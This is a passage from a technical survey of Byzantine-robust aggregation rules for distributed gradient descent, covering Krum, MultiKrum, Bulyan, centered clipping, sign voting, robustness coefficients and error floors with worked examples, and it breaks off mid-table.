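Averaging reduces the noise in honest gradients, but one Byzantine node can spoil its whole batch, so more than half of the batches must contain no Byzantine nodes. The number of batches k must satisfy 2(1 + ε)f ≤ k ≤ n, where n is the number of nodes, f is the number of Byzantine nodes and ε is any fixed positive number. For example, 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, could form 25 batches of four, of which at most 10 would be spoiled. Using more batches tolerates more Byzantine nodes, but in Chen and colleagues' analysis it also increases the error, which is up to √f times the best possible without faults. They suspect that this trade-off is an artifact of their proof. Seven nodes can be split evenly only into one batch, which gives the plain mean, or seven, which gives the geometric median. Bucketing, a later technique, also averages small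 groups before screening.

The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server has to approximate it. The approximation error can grow with the length of the longest vector, and a Byzantine node could exploit this. Chen and colleagues therefore discard batch averages longer than a set limit before approximating the median. The server's computation per round is then of order nd + fd log³N, where N is the total number of training examples.

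### Discarding by distance

A server could instead pick the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* shows that this withstands one Byzantine node but not two. Suppose the first Byzantine node has moved the mean of the seven vectors to (8.43, −5.93), and an eighth node, also Byzantine, sends exactly that vector. The mean of all eight is then the same, and the mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, so the server picks the eighth vector.

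Krum, the rule that the paper proposes instead, ignores distant vectors:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. This sum is the vector's score.
3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score.

In the seven-point example, each score covers four neighbours. The rule selects (1.5, 1.5), which has the lowest score, 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. The point (1.5, 1) scores 2, the four corner points score 2.75 or 3.75, and the false point scores about 19,865. With the eighth vector added and f = 2, the eighth vector would score about 392 and would not be selected either.

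A Byzantine vector can still be selected, but only if it lies close to honest ones. Every honest vector has n − f − 1 other honest vectors, more than the number of neighbours used in its score, so distances between honest vectors limit that score. A selected Byzantine vector must score at least as low as every honest one. If n ≥ 2f + 3, its neighbours include at least one honest vector, so its low score also limits its distance from that vector.

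Computing and sorting all the distances takes time of order n²(d + log n). With 100 nodes, there are 4,950 pairs of vectors to compare in every round. Krum's output also keeps the noise of a single node's gradient, because Krum selects one vector without averaging.

The paper therefore adds m-Krum, in which the server picks a vector by Krum, sets it aside, repeats this until it has m vectors and averages them. This multiplies the computation by m and requires n − m > 2f + 2. With seven nodes, m can be at most 2, and averaging the two chosen vectors gives (1.5, 1.25). Another version takes less computation because it scores the vectors only once and averages the m best, but the 2017 paper left open whether it was resilient.

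Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call this version, which takes less computation, MultiKrum. They list many studies in which practitioners prefer it to Krum, and give the first proof that it is robust, with a bound on its robustness coefficient (a measure of worst-case error). The server can average up to n − f vectors. In the example, averaging the maximum of six gives the honest mean, (1.5, 1.42).

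Their proof requires only n ≥ 2f + 1, because their score counts n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than in the 2017 definition. An honest vector has exactly that many honest neighbours, so the bound on its score still holds. The result also covers Krum, which is the case m = 1. The 2017 paper left open whether n ≥ 2f + 3 was necessary, and this small change to the score makes it unnecessary.

### Combining distances and coordinates

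The distance between two vectors does not show which components differ. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each component of an honest gradient is off by about 0.01. The gradient is then about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 away from the true gradient. A false vector that is off by 10 in one component and correct in all the others is just as close.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed Bulyan to close this gap. It works in two stages:

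1. The server uses Krum, or another resilient rule, to pick one vector at a time until it has n − 2f of them.
2. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

The first stage removes vectors that are far from the others overall, and the second removes values that are extreme in one coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues require n ≥ 4f + 3, so the first stage selects at least 2f + 3 vectors, most of them honest. They prove that each coordinate of the output then differs from the honest values by at most the order of σ/√d, where σ² bounds the variance of an honest gradient. The server performs on the order of n²d operations, the same as for one run of Krum on a large model, because it can reuse the distances.

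This definition can leave Krum with too few vectors. For seven nodes the server must pick five vectors, and at the fifth pick only three remain, so each score covers 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) selects n − 2f − 2 vectors and averages n − 4f − 2 values instead, so every run of Krum has the 2f + 3 vectors it needs. With these numbers, the server picks (1.5, 1.5) from the seven points, then (1.5, 1), and then one of the four corner points, which are tied. If it takes the first in the list, (1, 1), the output is (1.5, 1).

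Bulyan therefore works only when fewer than a quarter of the nodes are Byzantine, and it discards many honest values. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, propose a variant called multi-Bulyan that discards fewer. They prove that it reaches (n − f)/n of the speed of plain averaging, or 90% with 100 nodes and f = 10.

### Limiting length

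Rules that look for a typical vector can fail even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of an odd number of honest nodes that each report +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median, Krum and Bulyan always return +1 or −1. They also trained a handwritten-digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Each gradient came from a single image, so gradients for the rare digits looked like outliers. The median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits.

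Their alternative, centered clipping, keeps every vector but limits its influence. The server starts from a reference vector v, normally the previous round's output, and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is the vector from node i, and τ is a length chosen in advance. The server uses any vector within τ of v unchanged. For any other vector, it shortens the difference from v to length τ without changing the direction of that difference. Gupta and Vaidya's second filter for regression also shortens long gradients, but it measures length from zero, whereas centered clipping measures it from v, an estimate of where the honest vectors should be.

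With v = (1, 1) and τ = 1, the false point's difference from v shrinks from (49, −51) to about (0.69, −0.72), and the output is (1.49, 1.21). In one step, f Byzantine nodes can shift the result by at most fτ/n, which is 0.14 here. The corner (2, 2) also loses some influence because its distance from v, 1.41, is greater than τ.

The server can repeat the step from the new v. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if a share δ of the nodes is Byzantine, l repetitions multiply the expected squared error of the starting point by about (9.7δ)ˡ, leaving an additional error proportional to δ and to the honest variance. Repetition shrinks the starting error only if δ is about 10% or less, so the proof doesn't cover the seven-point example, where one node in seven is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants and expect that the limit can be raised toward one half.

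Each step takes only on the order of nd operations. A single step is often enough in practice, and a single step is compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals to the server only the sum of the nodes' vectors. The rule can be used without knowing f, but it requires choosing τ. Setting τ too small also shortens honest vectors, while setting it too large lets attackers shift the result further. Robust gossip uses a similar form of clipping in networks without a server.

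| Rule | Principle | Output for the seven points | Order of cost | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | (8.43, −5.93) | nd | f = 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Discard by coordinate | (1.5, 1) | nd | n ≥ 2f + 1 |
| Trimmed mean | Discard by coordinate | (1.6, 1.3) | nd log n | n ≥ 2f + 1 |
| Geometric median | Minimise total distance | (1.57, 1.26) | nd + fd log³N (approximate, in batches) | n ≥ 2f + 1 |
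| Krum | Discard by distance | (1.5, 1.5) | n²(d + log n) | n ≥ 2f + 3 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | Discard by distance | (1.5, 1.42) | n²(d + log n) | n ≥ 2f + 1 |
| Bulyan | Distance, then coordinate | (1.5, 1) | n²d | n ≥ 4f + 3 |
| Centered clipping, one step | Limit length | (1.49, 1.21) | nd | f ≤ n/10 (proved) |

In this example, every rule except the mean gives a result within about 0.5 of the honest mean, so an easy outlier like (50, −50) does not show which rule is best. The designer also has to decide in advance which errors matter most, because a rule that discards vectors by distance can miss a single false component, while a rule that works by coordinate can lose accuracy as d grows.

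### Voting on signs

The most drastic way to limit a vector's length is to keep only the signs of its components. In Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues' *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018), each node sends one bit for the sign of each component of its gradient. The server takes a majority vote in each coordinate and sends the winning signs back. Every parameter then moves by the same fixed amount in the direction opposite its winning sign. This uses 32 times less communication than sending the gradients as 32-bit numbers.

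In the example, the honest nodes all vote (+, +) and the Byzantine node votes (+, −). Plus wins 7 to 0 in the first coordinate and 6 to 1 in the second, so the output is (+, +). With an odd number of nodes and no zeros, the result is always the sign of the coordinate-wise median.

Majority voting on gradient signs repeats the detection problem for each coordinate. The two hypotheses are that the true component is positive or negative. Each node makes a noisy decision and sends one bit, and the server applies the K-out-of-n rule with K set to a majority. A node that inverts its gradient acts like a sensor that always flips its report.

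The factor 1 − 2α appears in both analyses. When a share α of sensors always flip their bits, the gap between the two "yes" rates is multiplied by 1 − 2α. In Bernstein and colleagues' bound, the error from noise is proportional to 1/((1 − 2α)√n). If 30% of nodes invert their gradients, training needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many nodes to keep this error the same, close to the factor of seven for sensors. Neither analysis gives a guarantee once α reaches one half.

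The limit of one half again depends on a weak attacker. Bernstein and colleagues assume a "blind multiplicative adversary", which can multiply each component of its gradient by any number, but must choose the numbers before seeing the gradient. It can rescale, invert or randomise its report, but it cannot base its vote on the true sign. Attackers who know the true sign lower the limit, as colluding sensors do in detection. In training the limit can fall much further, because gradients are often so noisy that an honest node's sign is right barely more than half the time. If it is right 55% of the time, the limit is about 9%.

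Taking signs also discards size, which matters when the noise is lopsided. Suppose a component is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is +4.1, but on average nine nodes in ten vote "negative", and adding nodes makes the wrong result more certain. Bernstein and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. They found this nearly true of gradients from training an image classifier. Without that assumption, each node can average over more examples until its sign is reliable.

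### Rules that use trusted data

All these rules compare each vector with the others, so they need an honest majority. A server with some clean data can judge each vector separately. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, review several such rules. Zeno uses the clean data to score each gradient by how much it should reduce the model's error, and keeps the best. FLTrust computes a reference gradient from the clean data and weights each node's vector by the cosine of the angle between the two. ByGARS uses a similar reference to adjust the nodes' reputation scores over time. These rules can work with a Byzantine majority for the same reason that one trusted sensor could separate two groups of sensors in detection. However, they need clean data that resemble the nodes' data, which the server often lacks in federated learning.

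In Zuo and colleagues' rule H+, the server picks r components at random, measures how closely each node's values match those of a reference vector, and keeps the N best-matching nodes. It repeats this test K times with new components and averages the vectors of the nodes that pass every time. The comparisons take on the order of Knr operations, and since Kr is much smaller than the dimension d, the server checks only a small part of each vector.

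The similarity between a reference value x and a node's value y is |x|/(|y − x| + |x|), and the rule averages this over the chosen components. If the reference is the trimmed mean (1.6, 1.3), the false point (50, −50) has a similarity of 0.03 and the honest point (1.5, 1.5) has 0.90. The full score also subtracts a penalty based on the length of the chosen segment.

The reference can come from clean data or, if there are none, from another rule such as Krum or the geometric median. In the second case, H+ supplements the other rule and still needs an honest majority. In one test, 20% of the nodes sent random noise while the system learned to classify images into 100 categories. Krum alone reached 30% accuracy, and Krum followed by H+ reached 55%. Much of that gain probably comes from averaging many vectors, whereas Krum keeps only one. Random sampling also brings back a weakness that Bulyan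 fixes, since a vector with a single false component passes unless the server samples that component.

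## How the quality of a screening rule is measured

The false vector (50, −50) was too obvious to separate strong rules from weak ones. To compare rules properly, a designer needs a bound on each rule's error that holds whatever vectors the honest and Byzantine nodes send. Researchers have proposed several definitions of such a bound since 2017, and the later ones assume much less about the honest nodes.

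### Early definitions

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* introduced (α, f)-Byzantine resilience along with Krum. The definition assumes that the honest vectors are independent random estimates of the true gradient g, all from the same distribution. A rule qualifies if it meets two conditions whatever the f Byzantine nodes send:

- Its expected output points roughly the same way as g. Formally, the inner product of the two is at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖², where α is an angle below 90° and ‖g‖ is the length of g.
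- Its output is rarely very long. The averages of the second, third and fourth powers of its length stay within limits that depend only on the length of an honest gradient.

Krum meets these conditions only if the honest gradients contain little noise. With n = 10 and f = 2, the typical length of the noise must be less than a sixth of ‖g‖. A node can reduce its noise by averaging over more examples, but g shrinks toward zero as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails unless the noise shrinks to zero too. The angle α also depends on the noise and on g, so it cannot be used to score the rule itself. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) extends the definition to faults that affect different nodes in different coordinates. Neither the mean nor Krum withstands such faults.

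Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, removed the randomness. A rule F is (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · max ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S, and the maximum is over all pairs in S. The error is at most λ times the distance between the two honest vectors that are furthest apart. Anyone can check this bound from the rule's formula without knowing anything about the training.

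Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that λ is at least f/(n − f) for every rule. Minimum diameter averaging comes within a factor of two of this limit. In this rule, the server finds the set of n − f vectors with the smallest maximum pairwise distance and averages them. With 100 nodes and f = 20, it would have more than 10²⁰ sets to compare.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, keep the randomness but allow honest nodes to have different distributions. If the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ², the expected squared error must be at most cδρ², where δ is the share of Byzantine nodes and c is a constant. They call a rule an agnostic robust aggregator if it meets this bound without knowing ρ, which changes during training. Centered clipping does not qualify, because its clipping length τ has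 to suit ρ. Medians and Krum do not qualify on their own either. The bound requires zero error when there are no Byzantine nodes, but these rules still err in the last section's example, where an odd number of honest nodes each report +1 or −1.

### Error relative to the honest spread

The definition now in common use comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

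‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where the sum covers the vectors in S and |S| = n − f is their number. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of S. The right side is κ times the variance of S, which is the mean squared distance of its vectors from their own average. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better.

If S is the set of honest nodes, the definition limits the error in proportion to how much those nodes' vectors differ. The output must therefore be close to the vectors' average when they are nearly the same, and equal to it when they are identical.

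The inequality must hold for every set S because the server does not know which nodes are honest. Take the five reports 1, 2, 6, 7 and 1000 from the first section, with f = 1. The trimmed mean is 5. If 1000 is the false report, the honest average is 4 and the honest variance is 6.5, so the squared error is 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15 times the variance. If 1 is the false report, the honest average is 253.75 and the trimmed mean misses it by 248.75, but the variance is also much larger, so the ratio is only 0.33. For these reports, κ must be at least the largest ratio among the five possible honest sets. The definition tolerates a rule that discards an honest outlier because the outlier also raises the variance.

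A bound on κ also gives bounds under the two previous definitions, with λ = √(κ/2) and c = κn/(2f). The converse is much weaker, and a given λ guarantees only κ ≤ 2(n − f)λ², because the squared distance between two honest vectors can be up to 2(n − f) times the variance.

The change also removed a dependence on the size of the model. For rules that treat each coordinate separately, both sides of the inequality are sums over the coordinates, so a κ that is valid for single numbers is also valid for vectors of any length. For the coordinate-wise median with 100 nodes, f = 20 and a large model, Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula gives λ ≈ 11.2, while the κ proved by Allouah and colleagues implies λ ≈ 1.9.

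A small κ is desirable mainly because the error that remains after many training steps grows in proportion to it. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) also applies the definition outside training, to combining the outputs of several models. Coefficients from different papers are not always comparable. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) bounds the error instead of its square, and gives the geometric median a coefficient of 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)). For n = 10 and f = 2, this is 2.67, while the coefficient for the squared error is 7.11.

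The definition does not cover some of the rules in the last section. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that it excludes methods that score nodes against clean data, because these methods use information besides the n vectors.

### The lowest possible coefficient

No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this by considering a case where n − f nodes send 0 and the other f send 1.

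1. The n − f nodes that sent 0 may be the honest ones. Their variance is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0.
2. The f nodes that sent 1 may instead be honest, with f of the others Byzantine. The honest nodes then sent n − 2f zeros and f ones. Their average is f/(n − f) and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².
3. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it again outputs 0. The squared error is f²/(n − f)², and dividing by the variance gives f/(n − 2f).

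The quality of a screening rule can be measured by the smallest number κ such that, for any n − f nodes that could be the honest ones, the squared error between the rule's output and their average is at most κ times their variance. A smaller κ is better, but there is a limit to how small it can be. Suppose n = 10 and f = 2, and eight nodes send 0 while two send 1. If the two nodes sending 1 are Byzantine, the honest values are all 0 and have no variance, so the rule must output 0. If two of the nodes sending 0 are Byzantine instead, the honest average is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The rule receives the same values in both cases, so it still outputs 0. Its squared error is then 0.0625, so κ is at least 0.33. The same argument gives a lower bound of 0.125 when 10% of the nodes are Byzantine and 2 when 40% are.

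At f = n/2 it becomes infinite, which matches the one-half limit for a trusted server. If half the nodes send 0 and half send 1, the rule would have to output both values. The same argument works for any larger f, because the n nodes still contain two separate groups of n − f.

### Bounds for particular rules

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one κ is also (f, κ)-robust for every larger one, so a published κ may be larger than necessary because the proof is loose. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ*, the smallest valid κ, as the largest value that the ratio of squared error to honest variance can reach over all inputs and all honest sets. Any proof of (f, κ)-robustness gives an upper bound on κ*, and computing the ratio for any one input and honest set gives a lower bound.

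One such example for Krum is a nearly even split. Four honest nodes send −1, four other honest nodes send +1, and two Byzantine nodes also send +1. Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1, so κ* is at least 1 for all three rules. Bareilles and colleagues use a similar split to show that Krum's κ* is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) when n is even. With 100 nodes, 40 of them Byzantine, this bound is about 4.5.

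The proof of the upper bound for Krum uses the honest variance V and a score for each vector, which is the average squared distance from that vector to its n − f nearest vectors, including itself.

1. The lowest score is at most 2V. An honest vector's score is at most its average squared distance to the honest vectors, and the average of those distances over all honest pairs is 2V.
2. At least n − 2f of the selected vector's n − f nearest vectors are honest. Its typical distance from them is therefore at most √(2V(n − f)/(n − 2f)).
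3. The typical distance of those honest vectors from the honest average is at most √(V(n − f)/(n − 2f)).

Adding the two distances and squaring the sum gives κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f), or about 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues had a constant of 6 instead of 5.83.

For MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, at most f of the m can be Byzantine, so their influence shrinks as m grows. With m = n − f, Bareilles and colleagues prove

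κ* ≤ (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f)

and, for n > 3f, κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f). The theorem that states the upper bound for general m has its inequality sign printed backwards, but the proof and the paper's summary table have it the right way round.

The example behind the lower bound has f vectors at −1, n − 2f at 0 and f just below +1. For n = 10 and f = 2, MultiKrum averages the six zeros and the two vectors near +1, which gives about 0.25. If the two nodes near +1 are Byzantine, the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is then about 0.25 and the variance of the honest vectors is 0.1875, a ratio of about 1.33.

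The table gives the bounds for ten nodes, two of which are Byzantine. The bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 7.11 |
| Geometric median | 1 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 1 | 7.77 |
| MultiKrum, m = 8 | 1.33 | 4.43 |

MultiKrum has a lower upper bound on κ* than Krum, but this does not prove that its κ* is lower, because the two ranges overlap for every n and f. MultiKrum's upper bound is above n/(n − 2f), and Krum's lower bound is below it. The evidence for preferring MultiKrum is still mainly experimental. The upper bound also improves only when m, the number of vectors averaged, is large enough. With ten nodes and f = 2, averaging fewer than five vectors gives no better bound than Krum.

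Bareilles and colleagues gave the first direct bound on MultiKrum's κ* in 2026. They describe it as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but Farhadkhani and colleagues had already shown that the distance from any vector MultiKrum selects to any honest vector is at most a fixed multiple of the largest distance between two honest vectors. For ten nodes that multiple is 2.15, which implies κ* ≤ 74. The 2026 bound of 4.43 is much tighter. The exact κ* of the trimmed mean and of both medians is still unknown.

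### Averaging before screening

Krum and the medians have a κ* of about 1 or more even when very few nodes are Byzantine, although the universal minimum is then close to zero. They output one typical value, so when the honest nodes are split, a single Byzantine vote can decide which side that value comes from. Averaging some of the inputs before screening reduces this problem because the averages differ less than the original vectors.

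In the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the n vectors, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. Averaging divides the expected squared distance between honest buckets by s. However, f Byzantine nodes may land in f different buckets, making the Byzantine share up to s times larger, so s can be at most n/(2f). With a suitable s, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median falls to the order of δρ², which is the best possible. For Krum, the proof requires fewer than a quarter of the nodes to be Byzantine. In a test with unevenly distributed images of handwritten digits and no attackers, buckets of two raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 80% to 96%, compared with 99% for plain averaging.

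These guarantees hold on average over the shuffles, but not necessarily for every shuffle. If the server averages the earlier four reports of −1 and six of +1 in random pairs, the median of the five averages is 0, the honest average, with probability 20/21. Otherwise, every pair contains two equal numbers, the averages are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the median is 1, as it was without bucketing. Allouah and colleagues show that no bucket size guarantees a smaller spread in every shuffle, even without Byzantine nodes.

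Instead, they propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no randomness. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself, and then applies the rule. In the same example, each −1 has four −1s and four +1s among its eight nearest and becomes 0. Each +1 has six +1s and two −1s and becomes 0.5. Krum and the medians now return 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 instead of 1.

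If the original rule is (f, κ)-robust, the combination is (f, κ′)-robust with

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

After mixing, each honest node's new vector is close to the honest average, because any group of n − f nodes differs from the honest set in at most f members. For a rule with a bounded κ, mixing gives a κ′ of the order of f/n, the same order as the universal minimum when f is well below n/2. The constant is large, though. With 100 nodes, one of them Byzantine, the bound for Krum falls from 5.9 to 0.56, which is still more than 50 times the minimum. The formula can improve on κ only when f < n/9. For ten nodes with f = 2, it gives 2(κ + 1), which is worse than the original bound. Mixing also takes on the order of n²d operations, as does Krum.

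### What the coefficient does not predict

The breakdown point, the older measure from statistics, is one half for both medians and the trimmed mean, but it does not show how large a rule's error can be before the rule fails completely. *RoPoLL* (2026), which combines scores from panels of language-model judges, favors the geometric median over the trimmed mean because the geometric median needs no estimate of the share of bad judges, but notes that it is not the best estimator for large panels. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) adds that although only a majority can move the geometric median arbitrarily far, a large minority can still shift it significantly.

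Rules with the same breakdown point can have different coefficients κ*. With 100 nodes, one of them Byzantine, κ* is at most 0.06 for the trimmed mean and at least 0.98 for either median.

Statisticians who study robust mean estimation usually try to estimate the true mean of a distribution instead of the average of the honest samples, so part of their error shrinks with more data. For example, *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026) uses a trimmed mean to tell two candidate means apart. The test is reliable once the squared distance between the two means, divided by the variance, exceeds a constant multiple of ε (the corrupted share) or 1/N (where N is the number of samples), whichever is larger. The robustness coefficient has no counterpart to the 1/N term, because its definition makes no assumption about where the honest vectors come from.

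Even when a rule has a small κ, its error can grow with dimension, as described in the last section. If honest gradients have standard deviation σ in every direction, their total variance is dσ², so even a rule whose κ is of the order of the Byzantine share may have an error √d times the best possible. Distances do not reveal a Byzantine vector whose whole deviation is in one direction. Methods that look for such directions can detect it, but Karimireddy and colleagues note that these methods take on the order of d² operations, too many for large models.

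The coefficient reflects only how far a rule's output is from the honest average. If the honest average is (1, 0), the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 0) count as equally wrong, but only (2, 0) moves the model in the right direction. The coefficient also describes the rule's error on the worst inputs in a single round, and those inputs may never occur in practice.

Experiments by Allouah and colleagues show that ranking rules by their bounds on κ can be a poor guide to accuracy. They trained a digit classifier on 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine, with very different data across nodes, and recorded each rule's lowest accuracy over five attacks. The trimmed mean, whose κ is at most 3.9, reached 27%, while the geometric median, whose κ is at most 8.3, reached 58%. Adding nearest-neighbour mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy to 79%, although the formula for κ′ gives a worse bound of about 12. Allouah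 and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis could explain the improvement.

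## Training a model through a server

A small robustness coefficient κ limits how far a screening rule's output can be from the honest average in one round. But training applies the rule thousands of times, and small errors in the same direction can add up to a large change in the model.

### Gradient descent with a screening rule

In distributed gradient descent, each node i measures the error of a model with parameters x on its own data by a loss ℓᵢ(x). One round has four steps:

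1. The server sends x to every node.
2. Each node computes the gradient of its loss at x and sends it back.
3. The server averages the gradients.
4. It moves x against the average, by a distance that depends on the step size γ.

The Byzantine-robust version changes only step 3. The server applies a rule such as the trimmed mean to the n vectors instead of averaging them.

The goal is to minimise the average loss of the h honest nodes,

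ℓ(x) = (1/h) Σ ℓᵢ(x), summed over honest i

The loss ℓ weights honest nodes equally and excludes Byzantine nodes' data. Minimizing ℓ is intractable in general for neural networks, so most of the theory is about finding a point where the squared gradient norm ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² is small. Allouah and colleagues call a training method (f, ε)-resilient if it always outputs a model with ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≤ ε despite f Byzantine nodes.

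The first sharp results were for honest nodes that draw their data from the same distribution. Yin and colleagues found that the best possible error, ignoring constants, is (1/√s)(α + 1/√n), where n is the number of nodes, s is the number of examples per node and α is the share of nodes that are Byzantine. For 100 nodes with 10,000 examples each, this is 0.001 if all the nodes are honest and 0.002 if 10% are Byzantine. The error approaches zero as s grows, because the honest gradients all approach the same vector and false gradients that differ from it become easier to detect.

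### Why honest gradients differ

Two things usually keep honest gradients apart. One is sampling noise. To save time, a node computes its gradient from a small random batch of examples, and σ² bounds the variance this causes. The other is heterogeneity, the difference between nodes' data, which remains even if every node uses all its examples. The usual model for it is

(1/h) Σ ‖∇ℓᵢ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇ℓ(x)‖²

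G bounds the disagreement where ∇ℓ(x) is zero, and B allows more disagreement where the gradient is large. Many analyses set B to 0, but Ruan and colleagues point out that this rules out even simple least-squares regression. Suppose two nodes have losses x²/2 and 3x²/2. Their gradients, x and 3x, each differ from the average by |x|, which exceeds any fixed G when x is far enough from 0. With B = ½, the condition holds with G = 0, since both losses are minimized at x = 0.

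Consider first full gradients and B = 0. The rule's output is then ∇ℓ(x) + e, where the error e satisfies ‖e‖² ≤ κG². If L bounds how fast the gradient can change and the step size is 1/L, one round gives

ℓ(new x) ≤ ℓ(x) − (‖∇ℓ(x)‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2L)

The loss falls as long as the honest gradient is longer than the error, so progress is certain only until ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² reaches κG². The server cannot compute ∇ℓ(x), so it keeps the model at which the rule's output was shortest. For that model, Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds

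‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(ℓ(x₀) − ℓ*)/T

where x₀ is the starting model and ℓ* the lowest possible loss. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first, which is an error floor.

Some floor is unavoidable, as the last section's example of eight zeros and two ones shows. If each node's number c defines its loss, (x − c)²/2, the best model is 0 or 0.25, depending on which two nodes are Byzantine. The nodes send the same messages in both cases, in every round, so records of past rounds do not help the server tell the cases apart. Any x the server chooses is at least 0.125 from the best model in one of the cases, so the squared gradient there is at least 0.0156, or G²/12. For general n and f, the same argument gives a floor of (f/(n − 2f))G²/4. Allouah and colleagues quote a limit of order (f/n)G² for all methods, and nearest-neighbour mixing reaches that order because it reduces κ to order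 f/n.

### Noise, history and momentum

With small batches, honest nodes send different gradients even when they all have the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this alone puts a lower bound on the error of any method that ignores which node sent which vector, including every rule that uses only the current round. For strongly convex losses with curvature μ, the excess loss stays at least of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the Byzantine share, however many rounds the server runs.

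An example with one parameter, 100 nodes and f = 20 shows the reason:

- Case A: the true gradient is x. All 80 honest nodes report exactly x, and 20 nodes are Byzantine.
- Case B: every node is honest but noisy. Each reports x − 10 with probability 10% and x otherwise, so the true gradient is x − 1 and the best model is 1 instead of 0.

In case B, about ten reports per round equal x − 10, and almost never more than 20 do. The Byzantine nodes in case A can copy this by drawing a random number from the same distribution each round and having that many of them send x − 10. A server that looks only at the values therefore can't tell the two cases apart, and in one of them it ends at least 0.5 from the best model.

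Knowing which node sent each report would distinguish the two cases, because the odd reports always come from the same 20 nodes in case A and from all 100 in case B. This requires the Byzantine nodes to stay the same throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set could misbehave in each round, the floor would apply to every method.

Their remedy, worker momentum, uses history without any record-keeping at the server. Each honest node sends a running average of its gradients:

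mᵢ(t) = β mᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β) gᵢ(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is the node's gradient in round t, and β is between 0 and 1. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. If the model hardly moves in that time, the variance of honest noise falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value, because the noise is independent from round to round. This is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99. Averaging does not enlarge the push of a Byzantine node that pushes in the same direction every round, so the push stands out against a much smaller spread.

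In the example, β = 0.99 reduces the spread of honest reports in case B from 3 to about 0.2, so all 100 nodes send values near x − 1. In case A, 80 nodes still send x. A trimmed mean with f = 20 now returns x in case A and about x − 1 in case B, whereas on the raw gradients it returned x in both.

However, a running average contains gradients from older versions of the model, so β can approach 1 only as the step size shrinks. Ruan and colleagues set β = 1 − 32γL with a step size γ proportional to 1/√T, so the noise in the honest messages goes to zero as T grows.

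For nodes with identical data, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

√(σ²(1/n + δ)/T)

This bound approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows. With 100 nodes, a Byzantine share of 10% raises 1/n + δ from 0.01 to 0.11, so training needs about eleven times as many rounds for the same accuracy. Adding nodes shrinks only the 1/n term. With a variant of momentum that corrects for the age of the gradients, the bound shrinks as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2).

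### The floor that remains

Ruan and colleagues combine noise and heterogeneity in one analysis, for any rule with robustness coefficient κ. Constants aside, their floors for the average squared gradient are:

| Method | Error floor |
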